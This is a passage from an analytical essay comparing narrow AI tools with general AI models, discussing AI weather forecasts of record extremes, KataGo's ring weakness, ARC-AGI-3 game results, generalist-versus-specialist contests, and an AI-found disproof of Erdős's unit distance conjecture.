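The AI models were mostly more accurate than the physics-based model HRES across all weather, but HRES beat every AI model on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the highest value in the training data.

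In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that much of this came from an unfair comparison. Developers trained those AI models to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If a day has an even chance of reaching 30°C or 40°C, such a model should forecast 35°C, so it will miss a 40°C record even if it has learned the odds perfectly. HRES produces one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 40°C.

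They therefore tested newer AI models that produce a set of possible forecasts, and compared these with a set of 50 from ECMWF's physics-based system. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, while between 9% and 17% were hotter than every forecast from Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. The AI models also gave better estimates of the probability that a record would be broken.

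This is strong evidence against a general rule that AI models fail on records, but it covers only temperature in a single year. A simple statistical correction to the physics-based forecasts cut their misses to between 9% and 16%, although the AI models still gave better probabilities. The result also depends on which reconstruction of the weather is used as the reference. The records shared by two standard reconstructions of 2022 make up only about half of the records in one and 40% in the other, and the AI models' advantage was no longer consistent when one of the two was the reference. The AI models again did better at 5,778 weather stations, though they missed about half of the records.

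The reply also doesn't contradict the hurricane experiment. A 40°C afternoon was new to London in July 2022 but is routine in Baghdad, so a model can often handle a heat record by learning from other places. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still have trouble beyond their training data.

AI forecasts of tropical cyclones show a similar split. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 forecast a storm's position better than the physics-based set for about 90% of the 41 storms scored in 2025, but underestimated the strongest winds. Ordinary large-scale winds steer most storms, but position forecasts can also fail when a storm does something rare. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on tracks overall but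 did badly on sudden turns.

People can often fix a weakness like this once they have identified it. Google DeepMind trained a model on a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones alongside its usual weather data. The database was about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes of weather data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model predicted wind strength better than a specialised physics-based hurricane model, and could forecast about a day or more further ahead with the same accuracy. Forecasters had known about the weakness for years and had kept careful records of the storms, whereas a state that meets a really new problem has no such knowledge or records.

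### New moves under old rules

Narrow systems can still do more than repeat what they have seen. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo won the game, and people still cite the move as an example of a machine finding something that people had missed.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn such ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that went with particular plans. They kept the patterns that contained something absent from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. They turned these into chess puzzles for four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, close to the top of the world rankings.

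Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the last grandmaster solved just one more than before. Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's answers and 24 of 52 afterward. The study had no comparison group, and the second set may have been easier, but the grandmasters' comments suggest they had learned something. In one position, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further out, provoked a pawn into attacking it, and only then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance left a weakness that made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later.

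So a state with only narrow tools can still get original ideas from them, which its experts can then use. But AlphaGo and AlphaZero found their original ideas under ideal conditions. The rules of Go and chess determine exactly what follows from any move, so a program can try a strange idea and see where it leads. Even fixed rules don't make the results reliable. KataGo had the same advantage and still lost to the rings, because no program can search every line to the end, and KataGo wrongly evaluated the positions where its search stopped.

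A change in the rules is harder. Suppose a Go federation announced that the player with less territory now wins. A human player could start losing on purpose within a minute, while KataGo would keep playing to win under the old rule until somebody retrained it. The new version would be easy to commission, since the new rule is clear and the program could practise against itself again. Governments have no perfect simulator for most of the rule changes they meet, such as a new law or a rival's new weapon.

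Weather is an in-between case. The laws of physics are the same in a record storm as in a mild one, but FourCastNet was trained only on examples of their effects. HRES has the equations written into it, which is probably why its errors grew so little when the weather broke records by a wide margin. A state should therefore be slow to retire old software with explicit rules when a learned system starts to outperform it on average.

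Sometimes the problem changes and the tool keeps solving the old one well. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm quite accurately, but the city still flooded, five people died, and insurers lost about $3 billion. By then, the hard part was protecting a desert city from so much water, and a better forecast would not have done that.

### Do the systems show when they are out of their depth?

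A visible failure at least gives people a reason to start building a new tool, but KataGo's win estimates often gave little warning that it was failing. In the games it lost, it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered the estimate only one move before it lost the ring. In some games the estimate swung wildly beforehand, which an alert operator might have noticed.

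The FourCastNet version trained without strong storms was no better. Sun and colleagues point out that it forecast a moderate storm in place of a devastating one and gave no sign of a problem. A common check is to run a model many times from slightly different starting points and see whether the forecasts agree. For Hurricane Lee, all the forecasts wrongly showed the storm weakening at first. The usual accuracy scores didn't reveal the problem either, because this version forecast ordinary weather as well as the others did.

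Comparing several AI models with one another is also a weaker check than it looks. Zhang and colleagues found that the models tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data. Disagreement between an AI model and a physics-based model would be a more useful warning of error.

Another option is to flag any case in which a measurement falls outside the range of the training data. This would have caught the hurricanes that were already stronger than those in the training data when the forecast began, but not those that started weak. It would also have missed the Dubai case, where the wind and humidity each had precedents in the area and only their combination was new. A check on the combination would have flagged that case, even though the forecast turned out to be good.

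A narrow system can sometimes warn its users of unusual events. In Wessel and colleagues' tests, WeatherNext 2's expected number of heat records was within about 3% of the number that occurred, so users could rely on its stated odds, at least for that kind of event. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's stated uncertainty was less reliable for cyclones. Developers can train a system to give reliable odds for risks that resemble those in its data, but this doesn't guarantee that it will warn users of other risks.

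KataGo's history gives a rough idea of how long a weakness can go unnoticed when the system fails without warning. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program heavily since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the rings before their attack in 2022. The first patch then took about five months to stop the original attacker. Finding the problem therefore took several times as long as this first, incomplete fix.

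In the earlier example of fast commissioning, a state with six uncovered problems a year cut its total from 360 problem-days to 36 by reducing the delay from 60 days to 6. If a tool's confident but wrong outputs hide each problem for 54 days before those six days begin, the total returns to 360. The state can look for such failures before a rival does by paying people to train attacking programs against its own tools. The ring attack took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, equivalent to a little over three weeks on a hundred processors.

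## Do general AI models cope better with unfamiliar tasks?

KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level, but it never learned an idea about rings of stones that a teacher can easily explain to a novice. Supporters of general agents expect broader systems to do better. Testing this requires tasks that nobody prepared the model for, and ordinary exams are unsuitable because a model may have practised thousands of similar questions. One of the best tests so far is a collection of small video games.

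### Measuring how fast a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. Skill by itself is a misleading measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough practice and computing power. A program trained this way can become superhuman at Go and still be unable to play draughts.

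Chollet gave a formula for this, which in simplified form is

intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the useful information the system starts with, including anything its programmers built in for the task. Experience is the information it gets from practice. The difficulty of generalising increases as the test differs more from the practice. Suppose two players with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent on this measure. Nobody can calculate the terms exactly, so the formula is mainly a guide to designing tests.

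Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released its third test in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that give the player no instructions, rules or goals. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of a few keys or click on a cell. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use what they have learned on harder levels.

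The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 games, 110 of which are private. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so general knowledge is little help. They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

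The score depends on how many actions the player takes. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and an AI takes 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If it takes 50, it gets 4%, and the test stops it there. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score, so a model that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score about 7%.

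The announcement gives the human score as 100%, but a typical person scores much lower. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level comes from roughly the median performer among those who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

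### From under 1% to almost 100%

At the launch, the best general model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their runs to find out why.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus identified within six moves that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container and then dip it to copy a target picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted its moves as a result.

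Early success could reinforce a mistake. Opus cleared the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. It tended to stick with a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one and then moved on to others.

But the test's setup caused some of this. In July, OpenAI pointed out that the standard software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

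Chollet accepted this kind of change. He considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but not software made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes scores for the standard setup and for the one that uses the model maker's own context management.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's context management, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the latest figures for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and for Google's Gemini 4 Argon:

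| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Maker's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard setup, at 81.2%. The right-hand column is a better guide to what a rival state could use, because a deployed agent would keep its memory. Memory doesn't explain all of the improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help and scored only 38.3% on easier games.

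On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's context management took fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and it took about half as many on average. This surprised the test's makers, who had expected AI to need more trial and error than people even after it could solve the games.

People are still much cheaper than Astra, whose best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. A state without general AI could put more than a dozen people on each game and still spend less. But hiring people wouldn't help much if the state needed answers to ten thousand unfamiliar problems the same day.

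### The tools Astra wrote for itself

While playing, Astra invented a shorthand, close to algebra, for noting where objects were, which controls moved them and the order of its planned moves. The Decoder had reported that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, did something similar.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen.

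So a general agent identified what it lacked, built several narrow tools and checked them during one game. A fixed portfolio of tools can't do this itself, although the programmers of a state that relies on one could. The agent's tools were short pieces of ordinary code for worlds that follow exact rules. Training a new neural network is a bigger job, and a separate test, PostTrainBench, measures how well agents do it.

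Weaker models can also do well if people tell them how to work. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what they had seen, and plan with it. In July this raised two Claude models to about 99% on the public games without retraining. The researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result, which slightly inflates the total.

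Such methods don't always carry over to new games. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build helper software using three public games, and then tried it on the others. On a variant of one game, software from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, Opus scored 0% with or without the software. Astra's result is more impressive because the games were private and nobody had given it a strategy for them.

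### A game always has a solution

ARC Prize does not describe Astra as artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed endings, and nothing changes while the player thinks. The same action in the same situation also always has the same effect, so a model can learn from a single test that a key rotates a block. A hospital may need hundreds of patients to learn whether a drug works.

The games also lack much of what made the power-line case hard. Each game is known to be solvable, because at least two people have solved it, and the screen changes when the player wins. In the power-line case, nobody knew that the failures had a common cause or which facts mattered, and the evidence was on top of a pole. Even an agent that had mastered all 135 games might not think to ask for a swab of that evidence.

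The result shows that a general model can work out an unfamiliar system from very little experience, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the problems that a state's tools don't cover would be solved by an agent. Faisal says the foundation is planning a fourth test, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

### Generalists against specialists

On familiar tasks, general models have quickly gained on specialist systems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini read the problems in English and solved five of six within the contest's time limit. It and an experimental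 general model from OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold.

This result doesn't clearly show that general models do better. Google had given its model extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions, and some tips on olympiad problems. Aristotle, a specialist system that Harmonic built around formal proofs, also solved five of the 2025 problems. AI has since moved beyond olympiad problems, and in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points.

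OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) makes a more direct comparison. The general model o1 was rated 1,673 on Codeforces, a programming contest site. OpenAI then turned o1 into a specialist, o1-ioi, by training it further on programming and adding a human-designed contest strategy. For each part of an olympiad problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, grouped the ones that behaved alike, and chose which to submit. It was rated 2,214 on Codeforces.

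The newer general model o3, which had no hand-made strategy, reached a rating of 2,724. On the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points and o3 scored about 396, above the gold threshold. o3 had also learned, without anyone designing the method, to write a slow, simple program to check the answers of its fast one.

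Specialising clearly helped o1, but a better general model overtook the specialist within months. A state with access to new general models could keep its specialists ahead by rebuilding them from each one. If it banned general models or fell behind in making them, its specialists could fall behind too.

General models have also been tried on tasks far from text. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a language model, but failing about two times in five is too often for factory use.

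Specialist programs are still far ahead of general models at chess. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for eight general models held by the website Kaggle in August 2025. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated its rating at around 1,200, the level of a casual player. Stockfish, a free chess engine, is much stronger than Carlsen. General models have improved since the tournament, but an engine examines millions of positions a second, which a model reasoning in words can't do. Both a civil servant and a general agent with a computer can download Stockfish.

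Results from the ARC Prize competition make the two harder to tell apart. Entries have to run offline. In December 2026, the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3, from the company Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, though the scores come from different sets of private games. An earlier Tufa entry, which won a prize in June, used a fairly small open model that wrote and ran Python code as it played. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that it did better when it improvised.

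The Tufa system is a narrow tool, since the team built it only for learning to play unfamiliar games. A portfolio could include tools like this that specialise in exploring an unfamiliar system and working out its rules. They might cover a much wider range of tasks than an ordinary narrow tool.

### Is a general model a portfolio in disguise?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, makes an argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that would, if correct, remove much of the general agent's advantage. He notes that AI laboratories pay a whole industry to build environments in which models practise jobs such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Human workers don't need to practise with every piece of software they might use, and Patel argues that models wouldn't need to either if they could really learn on the job.

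Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook job for deep learning. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the next small task would need another training run. People are valuable because they can learn hundreds of such tasks without a separate training run for each.

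If Patel is right, a general model is a very large set of narrow tools in one model. It would still be convenient, but it too would fail on unforeseen problems, and a state could match it by buying separate tools for the same tasks.

*ARC-AGI-3* took a similar view when the benchmark was released. It said that reasoning models could automate a field only if they already had enough knowledge of it and their answers could be checked exactly. The paper also describes how a laboratory could beat a test that supposedly can't be memorised. The laboratory can have a model generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, millions of times over, so the model may have little left to work out when it takes the test.

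The foundation thinks this happened to its first two tests, perhaps by accident. Its puzzles store colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the test instructions didn't mention the code. OpenAI's o3 also had some preparation for its breakthrough score of 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. When Chollet announced the score, he said that OpenAI had trained the system on the public puzzles (quoted in Willison, 2024).

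It's unclear whether the same thing happened with Astra. OpenAI had months to study the 25 public games and could have generated many imitations of them, but ARC Prize doesn't say in its account of the result whether OpenAI did so. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, but a laboratory could still train a model to be good at this general style of game.

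Even so, the result doesn't fit the strict version of the objection, in which the model already has a solution for each task. The private games were too different from one another for one solution to work on many of them, and Astra wrote its maze and patrol programs after it encountered the game. Training could instead have given it a method for exploring games and testing theories about them, much as years of set exercises teach people how to learn. That method would still have come from practice on bespoke tasks, but it would let the model handle tasks outside the practice set, an ability a fixed portfolio lacks.

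How far such a method reaches is less clear. The scores in ARC Prize's *Results* suggest that even closely related abilities can come apart:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the puzzles, but Sonnet scores nearly thirty times as high on the games. Different memory settings may explain some of these gaps. Tripling GPT-5.6's score, as OpenAI did on the public games, would still leave it far behind Sonnet.

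Across a wider range of tests, abilities tend to rise together. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in models' scores on standard benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found one dominant general factor. The next factor distinguished models that were good at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision, most clearly Anthropic's Claude models. This pattern seems to reflect what Anthropic chose to train for.

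This is weaker evidence against Patel than it seems. Scores would also rise together if laboratories with more money bought more practice in every subject, even if practice in one subject didn't help with any other.

A better test is to train a model on one subject and see how its performance changes in others. Huan and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), training copies of one model only on mathematics. Copies that learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, also improved in other subjects, while those that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at them. So training a general model in one subject can help it in another, depending on the training method, whereas training one tool in a portfolio cannot improve the others.

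Patel's macrophage problem is still hard for general models, because a laboratory's own habits may not be written down anywhere. A government has many jobs like this. Before relying on a general agent for them, it could copy the foundation's method. It would set aside real problems whose details were never put online, then give them to both the agent and a team of officials with narrow tools.

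## Does connecting distant fields require a single general system?

A hive expert and a dam expert could design the honeycomb dam together, but they may never meet, and if they do, they may not know what to talk about. A state with narrow tools needs to know how valuable such connections are, and whether people and separate tools can find them.

### Too many pairs to test

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. With *n* ideas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 200 ideas give 19,900 pairs and 400 give 79,800. A state that could test 100 pairs a year would need 199 years for the first set and 798 for the second. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by the supply of new ideas than by the capacity to turn them into something usable.

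Arranging the conversations is easier. If 200 specialists split into 100 new pairs each day, everyone can spend a day with everyone else in 199 days, though most of those days would be wasted.

Unusual combinations seem to help in science, at least in small numbers. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues searched the reference lists of 17.9 million papers for pairs of journals that are rarely cited together. About 9% of papers with mostly conventional pairs and a few very unusual ones reached the top 5% for citations. Papers with unusual pairs but no conventional core did little better than average. Teams were about 38% more likely than single authors to add unusual pairs to familiar material, which suggests that one person doesn't need to have all the knowledge. However, citations measure attention, and a paper can attract them for other reasons.

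Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on the website InnoCentive, with more than 12,000 scientists taking part. Solvers were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own field. Selection probably explains some of this, because companies tend to post what their own specialists couldn't solve, and outsiders may enter only when they think they have an answer.

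Posting a problem also means the company doesn't have to approach each field separately. It writes one description instead of arranging 199 meetings, and it doesn't need to know which field has the answer.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

People with Raynaud's syndrome lose circulation in their fingers when they get cold. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that medical papers on the syndrome described patients with thick blood, sticky platelets and blood vessels that narrowed too easily. A separate set of papers reported that fish oil thins the blood, makes platelets less sticky and relaxes blood vessels. The two sets of papers hardly ever cited each other, and nobody had published the obvious conclusion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small trial in 1989 found that it helped patients with the primary form of the syndrome,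 but not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

Swanson called this undiscovered public knowledge, and mathematics has some too. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two enthusiasts used GPT-5.2 to solve what they believed was an open problem of Paul Erdős, then learned within hours that Erdős had published the answer in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 supposedly open Erdős problems, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

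Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program called Arrowsmith to look for links like the fish oil one. In its basic form, a user picks two sets of papers, and the program lists words and phrases that appear in the titles of both, such as "blood viscosity". The user then decides which are worth following up. Arrowsmith is a narrow tool, but this version works only if somebody already suspects that the two fields are connected. Another kind of search starts from one topic and follows the shared terms outwards, so nobody has to suspect a second field in advance, but it produces far longer lists.

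A state could run the basic version on every pair of fields. If each of the 19,900 pairs gave 20 suggestions and a person needed ten minutes to judge each one, 40 people could judge them all in about a year. Testing the good suggestions would take far more resources, as Weitzman's model predicts.

This works when both fields use the same words for whatever connects them. The best-known connection an AI has made was harder to find, because somebody had to describe the problem differently before the other field's methods could help.

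### A question about dots

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Erdős asked how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart if *n* dots are placed on a flat sheet. A row of dots spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because each dot inside the grid has four neighbours and each pair contains two dots.

Erdős found a better way to use the grid. In a large grid, a typical dot has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Four are in its row or column, and eight are 3 steps one way and 4 the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1 and gives about 6*n* pairs. A distance of √65 is better still. Because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a typical dot has 16 others at that distance, which gives about 8*n* pairs.

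Mathematicians find such distances by treating the dots as numbers. The dot *a* across and *b* up becomes *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this system, called the Gaussian integers, some ordinary primes break into two factors. For example, 5 is (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 is (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Picking one factor of each and multiplying gives a step of length √65:

(2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*

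(2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*

Each further prime doubles the number of choices. But the primes get bigger, so the steps get longer and the grid has to grow to fit them. The number of partners per dot therefore keeps rising, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of dots could do much better. For large enough *n*, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^1.01, *n*^1.001 or any other fixed power of *n* above 1.

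In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to OpenAI's *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (2026), the proof replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians checked, simplified and commented on the proof.

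Their version builds on a system that adds the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 to the Gaussian integers. The prime 101 has one pair of factors among the Gaussian integers, which gives two choices. In the larger system it has 32 pairs, and picking one factor from each gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, choices. Some of these choices don't correspond to actual numbers, but enough of them do as the systems grow. The proof uses the same prime in larger and larger number systems, whereas Erdős had added more primes within a single system.

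A number in the larger system has 32 pairs of coordinates instead of one. The proof takes all the points in a limited region of this 64-dimensional space and puts them back on a flat sheet by keeping only one pair of coordinates for each. The special steps have length 1 in every pair of coordinates, so two points that differ by such a step are still exactly one unit apart on the sheet.

As the number system grows, the dots and the steps multiply. Suppose, to make the numbers simple, that each extra pair of coordinates multiplies the dots by 1,000 and the steps by 2. Ten pairs give 10³⁰ dots with 1,024 steps from each, and twenty give 10⁶⁰ dots with about a million. The number of steps from each dot is always roughly the tenth root of the number of dots, so the number of unit distances grows like *n*^1.1 and the conjecture is false.

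The actual gain is smaller. Will Sawin, one of the nine, improved the result to *n*^1.014. The extra factor, *n*^0.014, doesn't reach 10 until *n* has 72 digits, so nobody would have found it by drawing dots.

The points of a larger number system are usually more spread out, which could have cancelled the gain. But in the 1960s, Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build an endless tower of number systems in which the spread stays bounded. Number theorists knew this result well, and some had already used such towers to design codes and pack spheres.

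### Why nobody had looked there

The two fields were less distant than this makes them sound. Erdős's own grid argument relied on number theory, so geometers had known since 1946 that it was relevant. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists four things in Alon and colleagues' paper that a good mathematician would have needed to do to find the answer:

1. spend significant time on the problem at all
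2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős said repeatedly that it was true
3. believe that other number systems were worth a lot of effort
4. know enough about towers of number systems to see that existing theory could finish the job

Most people failed at the second. Bloom thinks mathematicians spent most of their effort trying to prove the conjecture. The Fields Medalist Tim Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered that the conjecture might be false. There was some evidence that it was true, since mathematicians had proved it for most other ways of measuring distance.

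The third was hard even for people who doubted the conjecture. As Sawin explains, the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one of the larger number systems and take points from a bigger and bigger region of it. This gives exactly the bound Erdős already had, whichever system one chooses, so changing the system doesn't seem to help. Jacob Tsimerman tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He also thought of letting the size increase, and found it "very scary" because such constructions take a lot of time and often fail.

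Many of the people who met the last condition did not meet the first. Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar, both number theorists, hadn't heard of the problem before they saw the solution, and Daniel Litt knew little more than the statement. Yet Erdős had offered $500 for an answer, and a standard book called it possibly the best-known problem in its area. Posting a problem publicly therefore doesn't guarantee that the right outsider will read it.

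Gowers tried to estimate how hard the problem was by asking how many hints an expert would have needed. If the shortest useful set of hints takes *k* bits of information, and the expert then needs time *t* to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*. The 2^*k* term is there because an expert without the hints could try every possible set. In this case the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which takes only one bit but is surprising. The second would be to generalise Erdős's construction. Sawin suggested a third, to use a sequence of ever larger number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers says he is speculating, but he thinks the full list would be fairly short. A proof with more surprising ideas, such as Guth and Katz's solution of a related problem about distances, would probably have needed many more hints.

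This is encouraging for a state that relies on specialists. If the missing hints amount to ten bits, there are only 1,024 possibilities. Many of them are advice that is good in most fields, such as "Spend a month assuming that we are wrong", and a manager could give it without understanding the problem.

### Knowledge, patience and doubt

Breadth of knowledge, persistence and a willingness to doubt the conjecture all contributed to the result, and a state might obtain each of them in a different way.

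The proof required breadth, because it uses a part of number theory that few geometers know, but a group of experts can have that breadth too. Wood believes that if someone had assembled the nine experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. Nobody can check this, and problems look easier once their solutions are known, but Wood has the relevant expertise. Wood adds that without the AI proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble the group.

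Willingness to doubt takes no special knowledge. According to Shankar, the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to build a counterexample rather than a proof. One line reads "Number fields deserve a closer look." This willingness can also change while the knowledge stays the same. The two enthusiasts in Quanta Magazine's account found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made problems sound easier than they were. A problem's reputation may discourage human experts just as much.

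The model's clearest advantage was patience. Tsimerman thinks AI systems can spend longer on confusing constructions without becoming overwhelmed. But patience is less useful without a sense of when to give up. Gowers has found that GPT-5.6 Pro's output often describes reducing a problem to a narrower one, which seems promising at first but not after it has happened five times, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. Gowers suggests that models lack a sense of when to give up partly because published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models have few examples to learn from.

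Most attempts by AI systems to solve open mathematical problems fail. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 interesting and difficult open problems with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four systems solved none. Announcements of individual successes can hide the failure rate, because laboratories seldom say how many problems they tried.

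In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model, or about 9% (6% if only full solutions count). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that a typical result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost the same, all the attempts together cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

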